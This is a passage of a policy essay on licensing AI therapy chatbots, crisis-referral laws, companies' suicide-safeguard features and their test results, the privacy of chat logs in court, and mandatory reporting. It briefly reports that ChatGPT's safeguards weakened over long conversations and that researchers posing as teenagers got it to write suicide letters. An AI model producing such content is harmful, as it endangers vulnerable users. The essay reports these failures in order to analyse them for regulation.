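A clinical trial can show whether people get better, which no examination can. In the Therabot trial, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot for four weeks and the rest to a waiting list. By then, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list.

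Researchers often divide the difference between groups by the spread of people's scores so that they can compare trials that used different questionnaires. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. At the four- and eight-week follow-ups, the effect was 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders. These effects are impressive, but the comparison with a waiting list inflates them.

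In a more demanding comparison, researchers at Limbic gave 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either a generative AI tool based on cognitive behavioural therapy or a digital workbook. People used the AI tool more often and for longer, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups. If that result holds for other products, a therapy chatbot may be worth licensing mainly because people are more willing to use it than a workbook.

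Trials of this size reveal little about rare failures. If a chatbot seriously failed one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have about a 10% chance of including at least one failure. The chance would be about the same for Nolla's first 100 patients, and about 22% for Doctronic's first 250 renewals in a group of medicines. Regulators would need about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and someone would still have to recognise it.

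A long supervised period could provide those numbers. But Emanuel, one of the three doctors and economists who proposed it, also thinks that as models become more accurate, doctors who oversee them may make the results worse (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*), presumably by overruling correct decisions. The two positions are compatible if clinicians review a system closely at the start and later mostly read conversations that have already ended, which lets them find faults without changing the replies.

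### When the licence holder can change overnight

A counsellor remains the same practitioner after being licensed, but a company can replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight. The evidence that earned the old model its licence may not apply to the new one. The obvious answer is to license each version separately and repeat the tests after every significant update. The annual retest that Bressman's team proposes would be too infrequent for a model that changes many times a year. Retesting software is much cheaper than re-examining people.

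Regulators would also need a record of what they had licensed. The ALEC draft makes companies keep an unalterable copy of each version for two years, so that an auditor can rerun the system as it was when it treated a particular patient. But the rule exempts parts the company cannot access, and the draft gives general-purpose language models as an example. A company that built a therapy service on another firm's model would have to preserve its own instructions but not the model that wrote the replies. An auditor investigating a death could then find that the model, which would be the most important evidence, no longer existed.

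A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions. The same model can teach algebra, counsel a grieving widow or play a psychiatrist called Emilie. Bergman told Penn LDI that reviewing models before release is the wrong approach for clinical AI, because the risk arises where people use the model. So a licence would have to cover a model together with its instructions and safeguards. This could work well for a Class C product with fixed instructions, but in a general assistant, Maya writes some of the instructions herself. If she tells it to stop being cautious and speak to her like an old friend, it may behave in ways that no examiner tested.

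Licensing software has its clearest advantage over licensing people when a licence is suspended. A psychiatrist who loses his licence may move away and call himself a psychotherapist, but a company can withdraw every copy of a faulty model within hours. However, every user then loses it at once. When a state suspends a counsellor, perhaps a few dozen clients need someone else. If it suspended an assistant that millions of people use for emotional support, there would be nowhere near enough counsellors to take them. Regulators might therefore hesitate to act even on good evidence of harm. A state could reduce this problem by requiring the company to keep an earlier licensed version available for users while engineers fixed the fault, though this would not help if the earlier version had the same fault.

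The threat of suspension also works only if it influences someone, and it does not influence a model as it would a clinician worried about their career. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that no AI system takes on professional ethical duties, and that terms such as "AI doctor" mislead patients into thinking otherwise. A state licence might make this worse. The ALEC draft requires an autonomous service to tell patients that the state has licensed it, and some would probably take this as a promise that it is as good as a therapist.

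The draft makes the company the licence holder, so the penalty at least falls on someone who can respond to it. Losing the licence would be as serious for a company that sells only AI therapy as it is for a counsellor. The maker of a general assistant, however, would lose permission for a small part of what its product does and could keep selling the rest. It would also have to stop the assistant from giving therapy while still letting it discuss a bad week at work, and no state has yet drawn that line clearly enough for a company to follow.

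## Referral and help in a crisis

In the second week, Maya tells her assistant that she has thought about suicide. A counsellor who heard this would first ask her more questions. If her answers showed that she needed more help than the counsellor could give, the counsellor would have to refer her to someone who could provide it.

### What a referral involves

A full referral has four parts. The counsellor recognises that a problem is beyond her competence. She names an alternative that treats this problem, has room for a new client and charges what the client can pay. She helps the client get there, perhaps by calling the clinic with the client's permission and explaining the case. Then she checks whether the client went. If she gives only a name, and the clinic has a four-month waiting list, she may have abandoned her client, and abandonment is a ground for discipline in Illinois.

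Many counsellors treat suicidal clients themselves, so suicidal thoughts do not always require a referral. They ask whether the client has a plan and the means to carry it out, whether she has tried before, and what has stopped her from acting on her thoughts. They often write a short safety plan with her, which lists her warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make her home safer. If the danger seems immediate, the counsellor may ring a relative or get her to an emergency department.

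Someone who gives out a hotline number only names a source of help, and names the same one for everyone. The number is still useful because anyone in the United States can call or text 988, the national suicide and crisis line, free at any hour, and few clinics offer that. But whoever gave Maya the number would not learn whether she called.

### What the companion-chatbot laws require

State legislatures have mostly required a crisis hotline number but not the other parts of a referral. The New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to show a notice that refers the user to a crisis service such as 988. The law has applied since 5 November 2025, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard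 Law Takes Effect*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to publish the protocol. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referral notices they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

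The yearly count will be hard to interpret. A company could report a high number because it showed the notice to users who were not in danger, such as those who typed "dying of boredom." The state will not learn how many users called a hotline, or how many people in danger never saw the notice.

*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that some advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before it passed because they thought negotiations had weakened it. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept AI companions from children unless the companions were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that the stricter bill could become a total ban for minors.

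In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", presumably named after Adam Raine. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires more than a hotline number for users under 18. From July 2027, a company that determines that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that could seriously endanger the child, or give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line. A direct connection is much closer to a handover than a number is, although the child still has to start the connection. Companies that do not determine their users' ages must extend most of these protections to everyone. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the act also lets an injured child, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue the company.

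Other states have passed similar laws. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, found the same structure in all twelve they reviewed in June: a few rules covering all users, typically on disclosing AI and responding to self-harm, and further protections for minors. Illinois was not among the twelve.

Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to a therapist's duty. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, explains that if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral, the company must have a plan, based on clinical best practice, for "additional intervention". The law does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the chatbot could ask better questions or whether a person would have to step in. Washington's law, which takes effect the same day, covers eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm.

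### Whether these laws cover general assistants

The answer depends on whether a state defines a companion by what a chatbot can do or by what its maker designed it for.

| States | Which chatbots the law covers | Maya's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Public services that primarily simulate human conversation | Very probably covered |
| California, Washington | Systems that reply in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship | Probably covered |
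| New York, Oregon | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, with memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Probably not covered |

California's definition also requires that the chatbot be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Maya's assistant probably is, since she returns to it every night. The law excludes bots that people use only for purposes such as productivity, research or technical assistance, but that exclusion is a poor fit for an assistant that people also use for emotional support. Gluck also thinks the definitions in California and Washington may cover multipurpose assistants.

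Some evidence supports a narrower reading. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support, friendship or romance. A court might consult that description, but the statute does not mention marketing. According to the California Assembly, a trade group, the California Broadband & Video Association, complained that the definition was too broad and asked for New York's instead. Anthropic has published a crisis protocol for Claude that closely follows the wording of SB 243 without naming the law. The company may think the law covers Claude, or may just want to be safe.

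New York's definition is harder to meet because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* requires a companion to have all three features in the table. An assistant that remembered Maya's bad night and asked about it when she came back for help with a spreadsheet would come close to meeting it. But the law excludes systems whose makers primarily design and market them for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the maker of a general assistant would rely on that exclusion.

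### What the assistants do when a user is at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This appears to be its most recent estimate. OpenAI also estimated that one message in 2,000 contains explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

When a danger is this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company monitors a million users, of whom 1,500 show such signs. If its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 11,300 people, of whom only about one in eight will be at risk. That many false alarms is acceptable if the company only displays a hotline number, but not if it phones a family member.

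Anthropic and Google mainly show users ways to get help. Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan conversations on Claude.ai and show a banner with crisis lines for the user's country. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* adds that users may see a link to a free safety-planning tool from Koko, a non-profit, and that the banner will not reappear for about two hours. The company sends nothing from the conversation to the helpline, so Maya would have to explain everything again. In Gemini, users can call, text or chat with a hotline with one touch, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation, according to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). Google has also promised crisis lines $30 million over three years, which should help them answer the people chatbots send.

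Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI also began moving some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which the company says apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI went further in May 2026 with an optional feature, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that lets an adult nominate one trusted contact, who must accept the role. If the monitoring system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. OpenAI aims to have trained staff review the case within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in on the user.

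This is the closest thing to a handover that any of the three companies describes, and human review screens out many of the false alarms. But it works only for people who set it up in advance. If Maya had nominated her sister, a message sent at three in the morning might go unread until breakfast. Her sister would also have no training, although the message links to expert guidance.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) raised the idea of a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis. The company warned this would take time. It also said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police because of how private the conversations are.

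### How well models respond in tests

Anthropic's tests from late 2025 show why conversation length matters. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the company judged its models' responses appropriate.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several exchanges | 56% | 78% | 86% |
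| Taking over a troubled conversation midway | 36% | 73% | 91% |

For the last test, Anthropic used real conversations that people had shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly. The new model had to continue each conversation partway through, treating the earlier replies as its own. The test measures whether a model can recover from a poor start, so its results do not predict how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

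The scores for single messages are close to perfect, but Maya's conversations last for weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might give a hotline number at the first mention of suicide but a harmful answer many messages later. By October OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. In a separate test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders rated 91% of the new model's responses as compliant, up from 77% for the August version.

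A score of 91% is less exact than it sounds, because clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when OpenAI asked them to judge replies about mental health. A competent psychologist might therefore disagree with how some replies were scored, including some counted as successes.

Both companies tested their own models, which they have since replaced, and outside tests have been less favorable. Fortune (2025) described researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as 13-year-olds and, with little prompting, got ChatGPT to write suicide letters. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude through accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. But Common Sense Media concluded that a general assistant cannot reliably judge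 when to inform, listen or refer.

The published evidence is weakest for indirect cues, such as a user who starts giving away her belongings. Anthropic's single-message test included indirect expressions of distress, but the company reported scores only for clear risk and for harmless requests. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next. Clinicians advised on when ChatGPT should create the summaries and how long it should consider them. The summaries could help considerably with someone like Maya.

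### Whether people call, and whether it helps

There seems to be no good public evidence on how many people contact a hotline after a chatbot suggests it. The KFF poll did not establish whether AI had sent people to the professionals they later saw. McBain's survey gives some reason to doubt that many young people would call, because those who hide their chatbot use from everyone may also not want to describe their distress to a stranger on the phone.

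Companies could find out more without denying anyone help. They could show half of at-risk users a telephone number and the other half a button that connects them directly, then compare how many reach a counsellor. They would need the crisis lines to count the calls, because clicks don't show whether users spoke to anyone.

Anthropic tells users that studies consistently find crisis counselling reduces distress, but does not name the studies. The claim is plausible, and callers often report feeling better by the end of a call. Showing that hotlines prevent suicides is much harder, because researchers cannot ethically turn callers away at random, and people who call may differ from people who do not. A hotline is therefore a reasonable place to send Maya tonight, but there is less reason to think one call would be enough.

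### Applying the four questions to Maya's second week

The duty to refer prevents a client in serious danger from staying with a helper who cannot protect her instead of getting better help. Maya faces that risk because she may feel that she has already told someone, even though no person knows.

The duty assumes a helper who can recognise the limits of her competence, knows of suitable services, and can reach both the client and those services. It also assumes that the relationship will last long enough for her to check what happened. The assistant meets the first part of this fairly well. It can recognise an explicit statement about suicide, name a crisis line, encourage Maya to call it or wake her sister, and help her work out what to say. It may do some of this better than a tired counsellor, because it has as much time as Maya wants.

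An AI assistant can also ask the questions in a risk assessment. But a counsellor asks whether Maya has pills in the house in order to decide what to do next, which may be to stay with her, call an ambulance or see her again in the morning. If Maya's answers alarm the company that makes the assistant, it may not know her address or real name. A better model might estimate the danger more accurately than a counsellor could, but somebody would still have to act on the estimate.

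A handover needs an institution that has agreed to take the client. The company could arrange this by paying a crisis service to accept direct transfers and, with Maya's consent, sending it a short summary so that she does not have to start again. Some follow-up is already possible, since an assistant with memory could ask her the next evening whether she had called. But if she never opened the app again, the assistant could not tell whether she was better, had died or had just lost interest in it. A counsellor, by contrast, would telephone a client who missed an appointment after such a conversation.

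If lawmakers reduce the duty to recognising, naming and encouraging, Maya loses the person who takes responsibility for whether she gets help. The company could employ people to take on part of that responsibility, as OpenAI has begun to do for users with a trusted contact. Oregon's "additional intervention" could become a legal basis for requiring more if a court or regulator decided that the intervention must at some point include a person.

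### Whether automatic referral drives people away

Many people who work on suicide prevention worry about the opposite mistake of referring too quickly. If Maya admits to a passing thought of suicide and immediately gets a phone number, she may conclude that the subject is unwelcome and not mention it again. Ateev Mehrotra, who worked on a study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, told Fortune that the chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline. The study did not test what happens after the first reply.

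This worry is reasonable, but it applies more to ending the conversation with a referral than to making one. Anthropic's protocol has Claude stay supportive while a separate system shows the banner, and Gemini keeps its hotline button on the screen while the user keeps talking. Maya can then ignore the number at first and use it twenty minutes later. Repeating the referral probably does more harm than mentioning it once. A user who gets the same paragraph after every message will soon learn which words to avoid, and the detector will then have fewer warning signs to detect.

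Staying in the conversation is also risky, because if the assistant is good company at two in the morning, Maya may put off calling anyone who could come to her door. Some of the people suing OpenAI want ChatGPT to end such conversations, and a California bill, *AB 1988* (GovBuddy, 2026), proposed "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the bill as inactive. A pause would carry the same risks as ending the conversation, though for a shorter time.

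The current laws push companies towards giving a crisis line number early and often, because it is easier to prove that a referral was made than that a conversation was good. A state could correct for this by asking for different figures in the yearly reports: how many users reached a crisis line, how many kept talking after the referral, and how many stopped using the assistant.

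## Records, confidentiality and consent

When a client mentions suicide, a counsellor writes down what she asked, how the client answered and what they agreed to do. She will want that note a week later, after seeing twenty other people, and her supervisor or a colleague who takes over the case may want it too. If the client comes to harm, the note may be the best evidence of whether the counsellor took enough care.

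A full record usually includes the client's reasons for coming, a diagnosis, a treatment plan, signed consents and a brief note on each session. The American Psychological Association suggests keeping an adult's record for seven years after the last session unless the law sets a different period.

Maya's chat log is far more complete, since it contains every word that she and the assistant wrote. But it lacks a clinician's summary, which another clinician would look for first. A counsellor might sum up Maya's second week as "thoughts of suicide, no plan, sister knows, call Thursday". An emergency doctor could act on that in seconds, but with the log she would have to read pages and reach her own judgement. The assistant could write a summary, but no clinician would have checked it. Nobody has a professional duty to keep the log, and Maya could delete it out of embarrassment and lose her evidence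 of what the assistant told her.

### Confidentiality, HIPAA and privilege

Confidentiality is one of three legal protections for what a client says that people often confuse. It is a therapist's duty not to repeat what a client tells her unless the client agrees or the law makes an exception, for example when someone is in danger. Illinois's 2025 act on AI in therapy applied this duty to a licensed professional's records and her communications with people seeking therapy, but no licensed professional takes part in Maya's chats.

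Whether HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, protects information depends on who holds it. The law binds health insurers, most clinics and therapists, and the contractors who handle data for them. It therefore protects a sentence about suicide in a clinic's files but not in Maya's chat history. Even where HIPAA applies, it allows disclosure under court orders and some subpoenas, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out.

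Privilege keeps a conversation out of court. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed a man in 1991 and then had about fifty sessions with a licensed social worker. The man's family sued and asked for the social worker's notes. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not force the social worker to produce them. Robbins explains in *Against an AI Privilege* that the Court relied on two facts: nearly all states recognized such a privilege, and clinicians agreed that treatment depends on confidentiality. The Court also refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence case by case, because clients would then have to guess whether their words were protected. Illinois has its own privilege statute for state courts.

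None of the three covers Maya's chats. *AB 1979* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) states that systems like ChatGPT do not have to comply with HIPAA or California's medical-confidentiality law. Her main protection is the company's privacy policy, which the company can change.

Maya might also argue that the company had acted as her therapist. Illinois's confidentiality statute defines "therapist" broadly enough to include some unlicensed people, if the client reasonably believes they are allowed to provide therapy, but it excludes anyone the law prohibits from doing so. The company could answer that the 2025 act prohibits it from being a therapist, and if that answer succeeded, the ban would deprive Maya of the statute's protection.

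### Who could obtain Maya's log

Suppose Maya's sister seeks custody of her son, and Maya testifies that the boy's father beats him. The father's lawyer would want to read what Maya wrote about revenge.

| Who wants it | A counsellor's record | Maya's chat log |
|---|---|---|
| The father's lawyer | Privilege normally blocks him | He can demand it from Maya; whether he can get it from the company is unsettled |
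| Police | They need legal process, and privilege may still keep the record out of court | A warrant served on the company, or a search of Maya's phone |
| People suing the company over something else | Normally no access | Sometimes, without names |
| Staff and contractors | Colleagues who also owe confidentiality | Reviewers, under the company's own policies |

The answer in the first row depends on the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars companies that carry or store messages from giving the contents to private litigants. If the Act covers chatbots, the father's lawyer would have to ask Maya for the log, and she would probably have to hand it over if the judge found it relevant. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act does cover chatbots, since courts have long treated what people type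 into websites as electronic communications.

On 8 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs, with narrow redactions and an exception for conversations about weapons and explosives. Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which wanted her chats kept secret. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This finding is narrower than a ruling that the act does not apply, but the father's lawyer can cite it.

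She also observed that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. Van Rootselaar is dead, so the only party left to defend her privacy was a company that the chats might embarrass. A counsellor who resists a subpoena usually has less of her own reputation at stake.

Police can obtain chats more easily. OpenAI's policy is to give them the content of chats only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, while Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous because it also mentions subpoenas. Investigators may also get chats without going through the company. When FBI agents searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, they seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, which he had used to work on his defence. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents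 because Claude is not an attorney. He added that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company train on users' chats and disclose them to third parties.

The first reason would apply equally to therapy. The second is less persuasive, because clinics also notify patients of who may receive their records, including regulators, and this does not destroy the privilege. The better distinction is that a clinic may not use a patient's sessions to improve a commercial product.

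A New York state judge reached a different result in June 2026, blocking a subpoena to OpenAI for a businessman's ChatGPT records. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) explains that he was representing himself, so the chats counted as his preparation for the lawsuit. That reasoning would not apply to Maya's two a.m. messages to her assistant, because she was not preparing for a lawsuit.

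### How long the log lasts

Under policies published in late 2025, OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then normally erased them within 30 days. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but kept those that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them sooner. Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. Otherwise, it erased them within 30 days of the user deleting them.

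A court can override all of this. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) describes how a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to retain ChatGPT users' queries on 13 May 2025, in the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The order covered deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI objected that this would force it to abandon its privacy norms. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (Belanger, 2025) reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected this objection, noting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings. The duty to save new chats ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had saved. A user who confessed to an affair in June and then deleted the chat could not have it erased, even though she had no part in the lawsuit.

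The newspapers then asked for copies, and in November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed. She held that removing those details and limiting who could see the logs was enough to protect users (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). According to the law firm Jones Walker, he reasoned in part that users had "voluntarily submitted" their communications to OpenAI, unlike people whose telephones the government taps. In March another order covered tens of millions of logs (Schliep, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*, 2026).

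For most users the risk from such orders is small. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs. If the total was 20 billion and the sample was random, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of being included, and a user with 100 conversations had about a one in ten chance that at least one was. A lawyer who reads a stranger's chat is also unlikely to know who wrote it. But removing names protects Maya less than it protects someone who asked for a recipe, because anyone who knew her family could recognise her from what she wrote about her sister, her nephew and his father.

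### The proposal for an "AI privilege"

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an "AI privilege". Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, quote him as saying that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". A *New York Times* essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Chatbot confessions*, bases a similar proposal on the reasoning in *Jaffee*. It argues that if the benefits of candid conversation with a therapist outweigh the occasional loss of evidence, so do the benefits of candid conversation with AI.

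Robbins answers that privileges protect a relationship with a person who owes a duty of secrecy and can be disciplined for breaking it. He also sees no evidence that people need a privilege before they will confide in AI, since they already do. That point is weaker than it looks, because people also went to therapists before 1996, and a privilege is meant to affect how much they say once they are there. Still, supporters of an AI privilege have not shown that users hold back for fear of a subpoena, and most users have probably never thought about one.

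More practically, a privilege could hide the companies' own failures. The lawsuits over suicides depend heavily on transcripts. If the privilege belonged to the user, as a client's does, Maya could waive it and use her log against the company. But she could not easily obtain other users' logs to show that the same fault had hurt them.

The company's own access to chats also complicates the case for a privilege. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that it is hard to justify keeping chats from a court while the company studies them for training or advertising. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside firms review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Lawmakers who wanted a privilege would therefore first have to restrict what companies can do with chats, and those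 restrictions would help Maya even if she were never involved in a court case.

Roth and Wexler think privilege already covers chats in which a client needs the AI to help her communicate with her lawyer. By analogy, it might cover a diary that Maya kept with an AI assistant at her counsellor's request. In Illinois, though, the 2025 act would probably prevent the counsellor from making that request.

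### Consent and terms of use

Before treatment starts, a counsellor explains what it involves, what it costs, what the alternatives are and when she might have to break confidentiality. The client can ask questions, refuse, or change her mind later.

Illinois has extended this duty to therapists' own use of AI. Before using AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, a therapist must tell the client so in writing and state the specific purpose. The client must give specific written consent and can revoke it. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count as consent.

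OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position about its users. In August 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the claimant had accepted its terms and privacy policy, which say it may disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). That argument has some force in contract law. But Maya may have accepted those terms a year earlier, when she wanted help with a spreadsheet. A counsellor who relied on a form like that would not have obtained informed consent.

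A legislature could require companies to show a short notice when a user first brings up her mental health. The notice would state who may read the conversation, how long the company keeps it and how she can delete it. It would be a small interruption in the first week, when Maya describes her low mood, but she might stop typing if it first appeared just after she had mentioned suicide.

### Confidentiality rules for companies

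California has gone furthest in applying a therapist's duty of confidentiality to software. Its Confidentiality of Medical Information Act originally bound only providers, insurers and their contractors, so it did not protect symptoms that people typed into an app. Legislators extended the act to mental health apps in 2022 and reproductive health apps in 2023.

In 2026 AB 1979 did the same for health care chatbots, and it should take effect in January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) covers a generative AI system that gives human-like replies, uses a consumer's health or wellness information to support health services, and "is marketed as" doing so. A business that offers one to help people manage their health information or a medical condition must meet the same confidentiality standards as a health care provider. It may not sell that information or use it for marketing without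 the patient's authorisation, and it faces the same penalties as a clinic.

ChatGPT Health, which connects to users' medical records, is probably covered, and the Assembly committee named it as a target. An ordinary chat with a general assistant probably isn't covered, because the maker doesn't market the assistant for health. If Maya lived in California, the law might protect what she wrote about her mood in one part of an app but not in another.

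The California Legislature's *AB 1979* also does not change courts' powers, noting that the confidentiality law already allows disclosure under a court order, subpoena or search warrant. The act treats the company as a provider only for the purposes of that law, so it creates no privilege.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, fits general assistants better because its coverage doesn't depend on how a product is marketed. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future mental health, including information a company infers. A company needs consent to collect more than the requested service requires, and separate consent to share it. As in Illinois, accepting general terms doesn't count as consent. Users can have their data deleted and can sue. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue. Neither law would normally protect Maya in Illinois.

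The Federal Trade Commission can act in every state. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of promising to keep users' health information private and then passing email addresses and answers from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which covers makers of general-purpose AI assistants as well as therapy companies. A company that promises little privacy is harder to accuse of deception, but the FTC also treated sharing health data without clear consent as unfair in itself.

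### Keeping logs or deleting them

In Illinois, an injured person normally has two years to sue. If a company erased every chat after 30 days, many claimants would have only their memories to rely on. But stored chats, like therapists' files, can leak or end up with a hostile lawyer. My Privacy Blog describes an unsecured database at the telehealth company Confidant Health that held intake notes and recordings of therapy sessions, though the company said fewer than 1% of the files were exposed.

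Robbins recommends keeping chats only briefly by default and having independent auditors check the companies. A company could do both by deleting most chats after 30 days but first setting aside a sample, with names removed, for the auditors. A simple random sample would include too few serious cases. At OpenAI's estimated rate, 10,000 users chosen at random in one week would include about 15 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the model mishandled 1% of such cases, the auditors would have about a 14% chance of seeing even one failure. Suppose they instead read 1,000 conversations that a detector had flagged, and one flag in eight was correct. Their chance would rise to about 70%, but the company would be keeping the conversations that users would most want it to delete.

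An audit sample also helps Maya only if it includes her own log. The company could instead encrypt her chats so that only she can unlock them. A company generally cannot hand over what it cannot read, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes. But a court could still order Maya to produce the log, and if she died, her family might be unable to unlock it. This encryption would also prevent OpenAI's staff from reviewing a conversation before alerting a trusted contact.

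A third option is a sealed copy that the company stores but may not use for training or advertising. Maya could open it, as could her family if she died, but anyone else would need a judge's permission. *AI & Privacy Protection*, a blog post, proposes a confidential mode in which a judge could grant permission only if there were a compelling need and no other source for the evidence. The father's lawyer would probably fail that test, because he could question Maya in court about her feelings towards the father. Under the post's proposal, the company would delete chats within a year unless the user explicitly agreed to keep them longer. Someone with two years to sue might not think to agree in time, so two years would be a safer default. With that change, a sealed copy would probably serve Maya better than the other two options, though she would have to trust the company to leave it sealed.

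## Mandatory reporting and the duty to protect others

In the third week, Maya tells her assistant that her brother-in-law beats his young son. In the fourth, she says she will take revenge on him. A counsellor who heard both would have to consider two exceptions to confidentiality. Mandatory reporting laws require her to tell a child-protection agency about suspected abuse, whoever is responsible for it. The duty to protect applies when her own client threatens somebody, and she may have to warn that person and the police.

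### Reporting suspected child abuse

Illinois makes counsellors, teachers, doctors and many other professionals mandated reporters. A counsellor must call the state's hotline immediately if she has reasonable cause to believe that a child known to her through her work may be suffering abuse or neglect. California's test is "reasonable suspicion", meaning that the facts would lead a reasonable person with the reporter's training to suspect abuse. The reporter needs no proof and does not have to investigate, which is the agency's job.

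Maya's counsellor has never met the nephew, so a lawyer could argue that she does not know him through her work. Hearing about him in a session probably counts, though, and she may report voluntarily even if it doesn't. She also has little reason to hesitate, because she is not liable if she reports in good faith and turns out to be wrong. A wilful failure to report is a misdemeanour that can bring almost a year in jail, and a second is a felony.

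A mandated reporter is personally responsible for making the report. If she works for an agency, she may tell her manager about the report, but the manager may not block or change it.

These laws uncover more abuse, but they can also lead to more reports that investigators can't confirm. Western Australia began to require reports of child sexual abuse in 2009. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) found that reports from professionals covered by the law rose from an average of 662 a year before it to 2,448 a year in the four years after it. Confirmed cases doubled from an average of 160 a year to 327, but the share of reports that investigators could confirm fell from 24% to 13%.

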